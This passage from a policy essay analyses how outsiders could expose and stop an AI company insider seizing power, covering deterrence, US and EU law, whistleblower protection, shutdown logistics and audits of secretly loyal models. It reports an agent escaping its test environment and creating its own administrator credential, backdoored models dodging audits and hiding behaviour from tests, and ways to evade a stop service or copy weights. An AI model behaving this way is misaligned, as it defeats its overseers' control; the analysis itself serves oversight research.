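| All at 0.8, belief shared | 26% | 64% |
| All at 0.8, with belief, rule, willingness and time shared | 26% | 40% |
| Belief shared at 0.4, the other five at 0.92 each | 26% | 39% |

A shared condition lowers the total only a little if it is likely to hold. In the last row it is unlikely to hold, and having four actors instead of one adds 13 percentage points rather than 44. Even a thousand actors could not raise the total above 40%, because in the other 60% of cases nobody believes the evidence. The same row describes state protection if the 0.4 is applied to willingness instead. On these numbers, making the evidence hard to deny would help far more than adding a fifth regulator.

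The calculation also overstates the chance of a remedy because it treats one actor's success as enough. If at least two of the four must succeed, as in the game with the leader and two players, the chance falls from 70% to 28%, even when their outcomes are independent.

It is too pessimistic in other respects. The conditions for a single actor are unlikely to be independent, because an attorney general who badly wants to act will look harder for authority and hire the engineers she lacks. In the extreme case where the six conditions are either all met or all unmet, her chance of meeting them is 80% rather than 26%. Splitting a response into more conditions also lowers the product, so a writer can make any remedy look hopeless by listing enough of them. Actors can also work together, with one supplying authority and another ability. Nobody has data from which to estimate any of these inputs,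 so neither the 70% nor the 39% is a usable forecast of what would follow a real exposure. But the difference between them shows that we learn little from counting the possible responders until we know what could stop them all.

### Reversing what has already happened

If the exposure comes after the executive has taken control of something, others face a fait accompli that they must reverse or accept. The political scientist Dan Altman (no connection to OpenAI's Sam Altman) has studied how states take territory this way. In slides published by NSI (2018), he contrasts it with coercion. To coerce a victim into handing something over, a state has to make credible threats. It can seize land without them, though credibility helps it keep the land afterwards.

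Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 and found that states gained land this way far more often than by coercion, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). His later data cover 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), these data show that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while states have kept seizing small regions and then trying to avoid a war.

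Reversing a takeover is harder than preventing it because the defender must now start the confrontation. A country that wants a neighbour's border province must decide whether to risk war by marching in, but once its troops are there, the owner must decide whether to risk war by attacking them. The occupier can use the province's roads and hills in its defence, and its leaders would hate to retreat in public. Similarly, a government could refuse to install an AI company's models and accept some delay. To remove them two years later, it would have to shut down working services, and the executive could use the models to resist.

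A rational victim reverses the change only if what it has lost is worth more than what it would have to sacrifice to get it back. This favours small gains, each too small to be worth reversing. An executive who places loyal models in one minor agency at a time never causes a single loss worth a crisis, even if the losses together would be. Altman's (2015) thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between such unilateral gains and the red lines meant to prevent them, so a vague red line encourages a challenger to take whatever lies just short of it.

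States often do fight back, however. They tend to accept the loss only when the territory isn't vital and they also expect restraint to bring a better settlement or help them deal with a more pressing threat. Otherwise they usually try to recover the territory at once, and most of these attempts succeed. The state that seized the land expected little resistance, so it may give the land up when it finds that it misjudged the owner's resolve or its own support abroad. Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to such misjudgements. By analogy, a prompt response that involved visible sacrifice could make an executive back down even after he had gained something, provided that he had expected no serious resistance. It would work less well against someone who was fighting to stay out of prison, since he couldn't return to safety just by giving up what he had gained.

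AI models differ from territory in ways that help both the company and its opponents. Everyone can see who occupies a province, and its owner can recover it whole, whereas an executive can keep secret copies of a model's weights. But a company still needs electricity, chips and customers from the society it is trying to control, while an army can hold a province without its former owner's help.

### Deterrence

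A more hopeful prediction is that few people will attempt a power grab if they expect to be caught and stopped, so there will seldom be one to expose. In Weingast's repeated game, the threat of joint resistance is a strong enough deterrent that nobody ever has to carry it out.

Suppose that a plotter gains G if he succeeds and loses L if others stop him, which happens with probability p. An attempt is worthwhile on average only if G is more than p/(1 − p) times L. If exposure is 90% likely and a remedy follows exposure 70% of the time, p is 0.63 and G must be more than about 1.7 times L. If a remedy follows only 26% of the time, G need only be about 0.3 times L. Exposure is equally likely in both cases, so most of its power to deter comes from what people expect to follow it. That includes punishment, which isn't a remedy but can deter a plotter because he fears prison before he makes the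 attempt.

The chief executive of a leading AI company could lose a fortune, a reputation and a lot of legitimate influence, and many such people would turn down a gamble that a desperate colonel might accept. But the record of coups suggests that the risk of failure may not be a strong deterrent. Officers launched around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, although roughly half failed. Public disapproval seems to have deterred them even less. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), Singh sees no reason to believe that military factions hesitate because public opinion is against them. However, his data include only attempted coups, so they can't show how many plotters privately gave up because they feared failure.

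Deterrence fails most obviously when the plotter expects to stay hidden or expects others to do nothing. It also fails when he overestimates his chances, like the states that unintentionally started wars by seizing small pieces of territory. And the threat does little to deter someone like Kastner's fictional executive, who expects the government to take much of L from him anyway.

A threat of exposure that would have prevented a power grab can backfire once the attempt is under way. An executive who learns that a newspaper will publish the logs tomorrow already faces prison. Stopping gains him little unless someone credibly offers him leniency, while finishing quickly might save him. Exposure could therefore lead him to speed up, leaving less time before the power grab becomes irreversible.

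If the threat of exposure deters most people, the remaining attempts will come mainly from those who have prepared for exposure or badly misjudged it. Those who prepared would be unusually hard to stop, while those who misjudged it would be unusually easy to stop. Outsiders might not know which group they were facing until they tried to stop them.

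## What the law in force forbids

Almost anyone outside the board who tries to stop an insider power grab will have to name the law it breaks, which depends on the part of the conduct they object to. In the newspaper case, the executive had the company's models trained to favour him, and the models left security holes in government software. A bolder executive might also keep the strongest model for a few people, mislead the board, lobby with better advice than any official could get, and finally seize government systems by force. US law is clearest about force, but by the time the executive uses it, it may be too late for anyone to respond.

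### Agreeing to use force

Seditious conspiracy is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of twenty years. Two or more people commit it if they agree to use force to overthrow the government, oppose its authority, seize its property or obstruct its laws. The agreement itself is the crime, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack. If the logs showed the executive and his team planning to send drones against officials, as in the Forethought scenario, the police could arrest them at once.

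Seditious conspiracy requires at least two people who agree to use force. Congress wrote that law in 1861, when nobody could overthrow a government alone. Kastner's fictional executive wins without force, as do the companies in the 80,000 Hours scenario. The executive also has no co-conspirator, because his AI system is not a legal person and the employees he deceived have agreed to nothing. A separate statute on rebellion and insurrection can apply to one person, but prosecutors have rarely used it, and it is unclear whether a court would call a bloodless takeover an insurrection.

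### Entering computers and planting holes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court read "exceed authorised access" narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department let him use the database, but only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether a person may open the files at all, whatever their reason.

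A chief executive is usually authorized to open any file in the company, so he does not break the law against unauthorized access by entering the training system for a corrupt purpose. The board could change that by withdrawing his access. If he then got in with an old password, he would be committing a crime, and the police would have a simple reason to act. Withdrawing his access would be one of the easiest useful steps after an exposure, but the board would have to be able and willing to do it.

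The executive is at greater legal risk over the agencies' computers than over his own company's. The same Act makes it a crime to knowingly send code to a computer and intentionally damage it without authorisation, and damage includes impairing a system's integrity. The agencies agreed to install the software but not the holes hidden in it, so prosecutors would have a good argument, and a better one if the executive's team had used a hole to get in. They could not use this law against slanted advice, because it does not damage a computer.

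### Lying to customers, investors and directors

If the company told the agencies that its models were impartial, and the agencies paid on that basis, the executive may have committed wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property through lies sent electronically. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that tricking someone into a contract with an important lie can be fraud even if the liar did not intend to cause a financial loss. But the aim must still be to get money or property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Court threw out the fraud convictions of two officials who had closed lanes to a New Jersey bridge to punish a mayor. Although they had abused their power and lied about it, they had not tried to obtain anyone's property. An executive who gave officials a free model to influence them could make the same defence.

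A charge of conspiring to defraud the United States would avoid this difficulty, since it covers agreements to obstruct the government's work by deceit even if nobody loses money. It probably fits the newspaper case better than any other federal crime, because several people worked together to distort the advice agencies received. But it again requires a human partner, and only federal prosecutors can bring it.

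Securities law protects investors from lies and half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the rule against misleading statements to sue over pure silence. A company that advertised its models' independence would therefore face more legal risk than one that never mentioned whom they served. Securities law offers a remedy in the sense used here, because a court can bar a person who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. But the bar comes only after a judgment or settlement, and the person keeps any shares.

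The duty of loyalty in Delaware company law comes closest to forbidding the secret training itself. Directors and officers must act in the company's interests rather than their own, and an executive who uses the company's computing power for private ends while deceiving the board breaches that duty. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove force, hacking or a lie to customers. Delaware's Court of Chancery regularly hears urgent business disputes and can issue an injunction within weeks.

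But executives owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders usually have to show first that the board cannot fairly decide the matter itself. The court can remove a disloyal director only after a felony conviction or an earlier judgment of disloyalty, and only if removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm to the company. If the plot would make the company more powerful and the directors supported it, the people best placed to enforce the duty would be complicit. Delaware's rules apply only to companies incorporated there, so they don't cover SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

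### What an executive may do openly

No US law generally requires a company to sell its best product, and antitrust law seldom forces even a monopolist to deal with its rivals. AI companies commonly use models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An executive who let only a few trusted people use the strongest model for several years would be doing the same thing for longer.

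The First Amendment protects lobbying as part of the right to petition the government. Lobbyists must disclose their clients, their spending and the issues they work on, but they may get their arguments from anywhere. An AI company executive who pays an official for a vote commits a crime, and the company might break campaign finance law by giving a candidate free AI services. But the executive breaks no law if he persuades the official by using a model that predicts exactly what will sway her. If this were exposed, the public would learn that he had an unfair advantage, and legislators would have to decide whether to forbid the practice in future.

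### California and New York

Three sets of rules specifically cover the most advanced models. California's SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's counterpart is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models.

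| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Providers that place models on the EU market, with more duties for the most advanced |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
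| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | Unsettled |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Power to halt a model | None | None, except a ban on operating without filing a disclosure statement | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

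Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must not make misleading statements about it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risks.

What the laws forbid depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in both states according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading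 the control of its developer or user.

A power grab could fail to meet almost every part of this definition. A stolen election kills nobody and damages no property. A cyberattack that the executive personally directs has human oversight, so it falls outside the definition. A secretly loyal model does not evade its developer's control if the developer's chief executive is controlling it. It might evade its user's control, since a government agency using the model would not know whom it really served. This is probably the best argument for applying the law to a secret loyalty, but prosecutors would still have to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

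The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. A model that hid its loyalty from the company's safety team might qualify, because the developer is the company and not its chief executive, but a model that deceived only customers would not. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which again requires a threat of mass casualties or enormous damage.

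The company's own promises may be easier to enforce. Its framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. If the company promises that no one person can alter a training run, and the executive altered one alone, the company has broken both its framework and the law. But a company can write a vaguer framework, or amend its existing one and publish its reasons within 30 days.

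The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every 35 minutes to rent computing power. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a company to stop training or using a model. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for a company whose most important customer is the government.

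*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's more modest purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. Quarterly summaries of internal use serve that purpose. A state official who had received a year of reassuring summaries could compare them with the leaked logs and show that the company had lied.

The bill New York's legislature first passed barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law drops that ban. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not say how the state would proceed against a company that failed to register. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE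 Act* explains that the law can apply wherever a company has its headquarters, so the state could pursue a Californian company whose models operate in New York.

New York is hiring people to enforce its law. On 17 November 2026, its attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement and give technical help to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Illinois will add independent safety audits in 2027. An auditor might find a secret loyalty sooner than an official reading the company's own summaries, but the audits check compliance with the same kind of safety rules.

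### The European Union

The EU's rules come closer to covering a political power grab. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A year of slanted advice to officials could plausibly count as harmful manipulation, even if nobody died as a result.

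The Commission's powers are also greater. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the provider to withdraw it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine, which for a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be as much as $1.5 billion. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that being told to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

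The procedure has several stages, and the European Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Both dates are within a month of the Office getting its powers, which is quick for a regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

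It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a model that a company never releases. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that helps little if the executive has no plans to release the model. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides. The Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, which might include advice written by an internal model, but it exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release.

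An introductory clause of the Act excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to serving others and people's rights are not affected. An executive who used a private model to gain political power in Europe would affect people's rights, so the exclusion would not apply. If he used it to gain power only in Washington, the Commission would have trouble explaining why European law applied.

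Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This may be the only rule discussed here that directly forbids what a secretly loyal AI adviser does. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover. But an investigator would have to prove that the advice was manipulative, that it changed a decision, and that the decision was likely to cause significant harm. An official who took bad advice might prefer to say that he relied on his own judgment.

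### The model that looked up its owner's opinions

Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions is the closest thing to a real case for testing these laws. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) cites it without naming Grok 4 or Musk, though a summary of the same work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, names both. xAI released Grok 4 late on a Wednesday in July 2025, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). By Friday, Willison had reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025).

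Willison asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". In another user's trial, it looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it wrote a long comparison of both sides. The system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. Partly for this reason, Willison doubted that anyone had intended the result. The Decoder found reports of similar searches on abortion and US immigration.

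If xAI had trained the model to do this on purpose and hidden the evidence, it would have used no force and accessed only its own computers. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it would not have helped, because a biased answer about a foreign war is not a catastrophic risk. Under the EU's general rules, models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's ban on manipulation did apply, but a regulator would have struggled to show that a one-word answer had caused anybody significant harm.

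Consumer protection law offers more grounds for action, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. The Decoder notes that xAI promoted the model as "truth-seeking", and Willison had paid $22.50 for a month's access. A customer who paid for independent answers and got the owner's opinions might have been deceived. The company would reply that "truth-seeking" is too vague to be false. It could also argue that newspaper owners have always been free to shape what their papers print, and that a government order to change a chatbot's politics would violate the First Amendment. US courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI output.

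So even a deliberate version would probably have broken no law clearly enough to support quick action. xAI fixed the problem quickly, so no legal action was needed. This counts in favour of exposure, since embarrassment can sometimes bring about a change that no regulator has the power to order. But any user who opened the model's reasoning could see the behaviour, and Musk gained very little from it. Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with open loyalties, while secret ones are designed to escape both. The new system prompt also did not change whatever the model had learned in training.

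### Reporting conduct that may be legal

An employee who saw the hidden version of this happening would have to decide whether it was safe to tell anyone. Most of the relevant people work in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. The main gap, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that the section does not protect reports of serious danger where the employer has broken no law. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the conduct is illegal, but given what the preceding pages describe, a lawyer could not promise her that a court would find her belief reasonable.

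The logs are probably trade secrets, so by disclosing them she risks her savings and, in the worst case, her liberty, as well as her job. A federal statute gives her immunity if she discloses them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so she may not be protected if it is unclear whether the conduct is illegal. She may also have signed a broad confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI points out that it can deter her anyway.

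*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a more obviously dangerous case. A company finds that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that even this company has broken the law, and an employee who knew this might well stay silent. If insiders report only clear violations, officials will hear least about new kinds of conduct that no legislature has yet considered.

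SB 53 narrows the gap by protecting employees who report specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, as well as breaches of the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, and an officer accused in a report is not entitled to see it in the regular briefing. A court can quickly order the company to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This is the only injunction that SB 53 itself provides, and it protects the employee's position but does not restrict the model.

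But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs training jobs may not qualify, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. The protection also does not cover disclosures to a newspaper, so the two engineers who vouched for the logs in the newspaper case could not rely on it.

Other places have broader rules. In Illinois, employees need only believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. New York's general whistleblower law has a similar provision. But a quiet seizure of political power does not obviously endanger health or safety. The EU's AI Office lets insiders report through a secure inbox, and Help Net Security says the office can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. Someone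 in California could use the inbox too, though anonymous reports are harder to verify.

Whistleblower protection that depends on a legal violation can work well where the rules are broad and well known. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. An engineer who could show that the executive had lied to investors could take her evidence to the SEC's well-tested whistleblower program. The difficulty is greatest for an employee who has seen only the training, before anyone has lied about it.

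### Stretching the broad laws

No statute mentions secret loyalties, but a determined prosecutor could turn to broader laws. Bullock and Arnold say that some very broad US criminal laws "can be creatively interpreted to prohibit a wide variety of behaviors". State civil law is broader still. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice and lets the attorney general seek an injunction. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so the attorney general could argue that a breach of the company's safety framework is also an unlawful business practice, and seek the injunction that SB 53 does not provide. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against persistent fraud or illegality in business on five days' notice.

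Public nuisance is broader still, since it covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Oklahoma used it to sue the drug maker Johnson & Johnson in 2017 for its part in the opioid crisis. A trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million in 2019. In 2021, four years after the suit began, the state's Supreme Court threw out the judgment, ruling that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. Similar suits elsewhere helped push drug companies into settlements worth billions.

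New technology makes such delays worse, because the conduct can change while the courts consider it. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that began in 1999, when its legality was unclear. Courts shut it down in 2001, but by then successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts found them legal until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005. An AI company could similarly retrain a model or move its work to another subsidiary while lawyers argued about the old arrangement.

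Courts can act much faster than this in an emergency. A judge can grant a temporary order within days, and a judge who had read the logs might be eager to. But to get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a party must normally show that it is likely to win the case and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order. The harm would be easy to argue. A party relying on a novel reading of an old law would have more trouble showing that it was likely to win, which would weaken its request for the only kind of order that would come in time.

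Criminal charges face a further obstacle, because defendants are entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids. In *Van Buren* and *Kelly*, prosecutors stretched broad statutes to cover conduct that almost everyone disliked, and the Supreme Court overturned the convictions. The Court's reluctance to read criminal statutes so broadly protects innocent people, including executives whom a hostile administration might want to punish. It also means that a cloud company could not rely on an attorney general's announcement of charges as a sign that it could safely cut off the executive. The company would have to ask its own lawyers whether the charges would hold, and they might advise it to keep honouring the contract until a judge had ruled.

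## Whether outsiders could physically and technically stop the insiders

Suppose a federal judge in the newspaper case does rule within days and orders the company to stop running its models. The Justice Department backs the court, but the chief executive announces that he will ignore both. Officials now have the authority and the will to act, but whether they can stop the models depends on buildings, cables, passwords and files, and on the people who look after them.

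According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), operators can switch off a model that runs on known infrastructure, but only if somebody recognises the danger in time, traces it to machines within reach, and interrupts it without causing something worse. The paper is about AI that endangers humanity, but the same conditions apply to AI controlled by the wrong person. Exposure would largely meet the first condition, because the logs show which models are involved and who is running them.

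### Carrying out the order

No government is known to have forced a shutdown on an AI company that resisted, so the times in this table are rough guesses for a large American company.

| Step | Who holds the switch | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the data centres | Cloud providers, chip suppliers, electricity companies | Hours for declared sites, perhaps months for hidden ones |
| Cut computing or power | Cloud provider, site operator, grid operator | Minutes once a willing person reaches the controls |
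| Revoke accounts | Company security staff, cloud provider | Minutes for known accounts, days or weeks for the rest |
| Secure the weights | Company staff, under police supervision | Days for known copies, with no certainty about others |
| Decide which models to trust | Outside auditors, rival developers | Weeks at least, and possibly never |

The main data centres would be easy to find because they are enormous, need grid connections and, if rented, have a landlord who can be traced. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the tools for a government-ordered halt are. It finds no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or to inspecting data centres. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety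 culture is broken*, so its records would cover most of the market. But Barnett and colleagues give their lowest rating to chips that can report their own location. Officials would therefore find the chips installed where the company said they would be, but might miss a few hundred moved to a warehouse.

The grid operator can cut power to a site, but the site's backup generators will then start, so somebody has to shut those down too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, or possibly with thermal imaging. It also warns against unplugging a building that houses important computing unrelated to AI. If the building also holds a hospital's records, for example, officials will want to switch off particular machines instead, and for that they need the cloud provider or the site's own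 technicians. The cloud provider is probably the most useful ally officials could have, because it can switch off those machines remotely.

The company's models may also be running on computers it does not own, such as its customers'. The legal scholar Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that control over AI agents is divided among so many parties that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. A model may have accounts that investigators do not know about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model created a new administrator credential for itself during the events that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Investigators who cancelled only the accounts on the company's list would have missed it. It is safer to cancel every credential and issue new ones to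 trusted people, but this also locks out honest engineers for a while.

### A stop mechanism that failed

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI took nearly two and a half hours to stop one of its own agents after a reviewer saw an alert about it, even though nobody in charge objected to stopping it. The agent, a research model in training, had got out of its closed test environment and begun sending questions to a public chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent received its first outside reply at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert at 10:02, and the reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. An automatic mechanism should then have ended the run, but it failed, which left staff confused about whether they were supposed to end it themselves. Someone did so at 12:34.

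A month earlier, OpenAI had said that teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Under that rule, the run should have ended at about 10:35, two hours before it did. The harm was slight, since the agent's first question was about the capital of France. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. David Robinson, who had just left a safety post at the company, wrote that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries.

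OpenAI then changed the mechanism. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that its research jobs depend on. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the software that runs a model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI already had separate ways to take down the models that serve the public.

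Control Room can stop a model in 35 seconds instead of two and a half hours, but the company's own staff operate it. An executive who controlled those staff could tell them not to stop his own jobs, or he could run a copy of the model on machines that don't rely on the service. OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, but the people checking also work for the company. However, if police took the service offline, they would block every research model that depends on it, without needing any engineer's cooperation.

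Perez also analyzed 1,213 of some 1,400 recorded cases of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop had been possible in principle, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring usually had somebody with the practical means to stop the system but no clear authority to do so. In cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the means were mostly missing. An executive's slanted advice to officials looks more like the first group and his drones would look more like the second, so a valid order might be nearly enough to stop the advice but of little use against the drones. However, two language models classified the cases, and a faulty car or a fraudulent video is only distantly comparable to a company defying a court.

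The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress proposed in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The bill applies when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. If a chief executive had trained the model to serve him, the company could truthfully say that the model was behaving as intended, and so argue that the bill did not apply.

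### Large buildings and small files

The company can easily hide its model's weights, even though it cannot hide its main data centres. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive and can be copied in about thirteen minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Police could need longer than that to get from the lobby to the server room, so it matters a great deal whether officials cut the network links before the executive learns that they are coming.

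Once a copy of a model's weights has left the company, nobody can recall it. A court can order the executive to hand over every copy, but if he swears that he has, investigators have no test that would show he kept none. Weights differ in this way from nearly everything else that police seize, such as a stolen painting, because seizing one copy doesn't stop someone from using another. Barnett and colleagues rated the security of model weights as needing significant further work, and they expected it to be very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once malicious actors had its weights.

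A stolen copy still needs computers to run on. Just holding the one-terabyte model in memory takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a machine of that size can do only a small fraction of the work the company's data centres did. It could write propaganda, look for weaknesses in software or advise a fugitive, but it could not serve every agency and bank that used the original, and few of them would knowingly connect to it. So if the executive's power came from a vast AI workforce, or from other organisations' reliance on his models, officials could take most of it away without finding the last copy. If it came from a single dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon, one copy might be enough.

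### Whether anyone can trust the model again

After the shutdown, officials have to decide whether to scrap, repair, or roll back models that half the government may have been using. All three options depend on being able to tell whether a model is loyal to the insiders.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built secretly loyal models to see whether auditors could catch them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views suggested the acts would benefit one politician. The models did this about 70% of the time in suitable test conversations. In other conversations they behaved almost exactly like the originals.

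The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. When they did not know which politician the model served, five standard techniques detected nothing in 30 attempts each, even if the auditors knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best result was five detections in 30 attempts (17%), and many combinations of model and technique still detected nothing. An exposure like the one in the newspaper case would similarly tell auditors that the beneficiary was the chief executive, but this would help them only to a limited extent.

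Logs that also revealed the trigger would help more. With both facts, an automated auditor brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But models without the loyalty training also gave answers that looked loyal, and the smallest did so 70% of the time, so the auditor could have wrongly flagged a model that had no secret loyalty. Repeating the same test with other politicians' names worked better. In one such comparison, the model favoured its own politician in 18% of attempts and each of four others in 4% to 8%. This supports the more hopeful view in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that a loyalty to a particular person gives defenders something definite to test for.

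Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data, and it picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the total, although its precision fell as the share shrank. Investigators might learn more from the company's training records than from questioning the model, if they seize the records before anyone deletes them. They would also have the model's weights and could examine its internal workings, a method Lamerton and Roger did not test. In earlier experiments they cite, researchers used this method to uncover hidden objectives after direct questioning had failed.

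Showing that a repair has worked is harder still. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which hidden behaviour survived safety training, and further training against it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. If a repaired model passes its tests, the hidden behaviour may be gone, or the model may have learned to recognise the tests. More tests of the same kind can't show which. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also asks whether hidden behaviour survives when developers turn a model into a safety classifier, a program that screens other models' output. If it does, some of the tools used to check the suspect model could share its loyalty.

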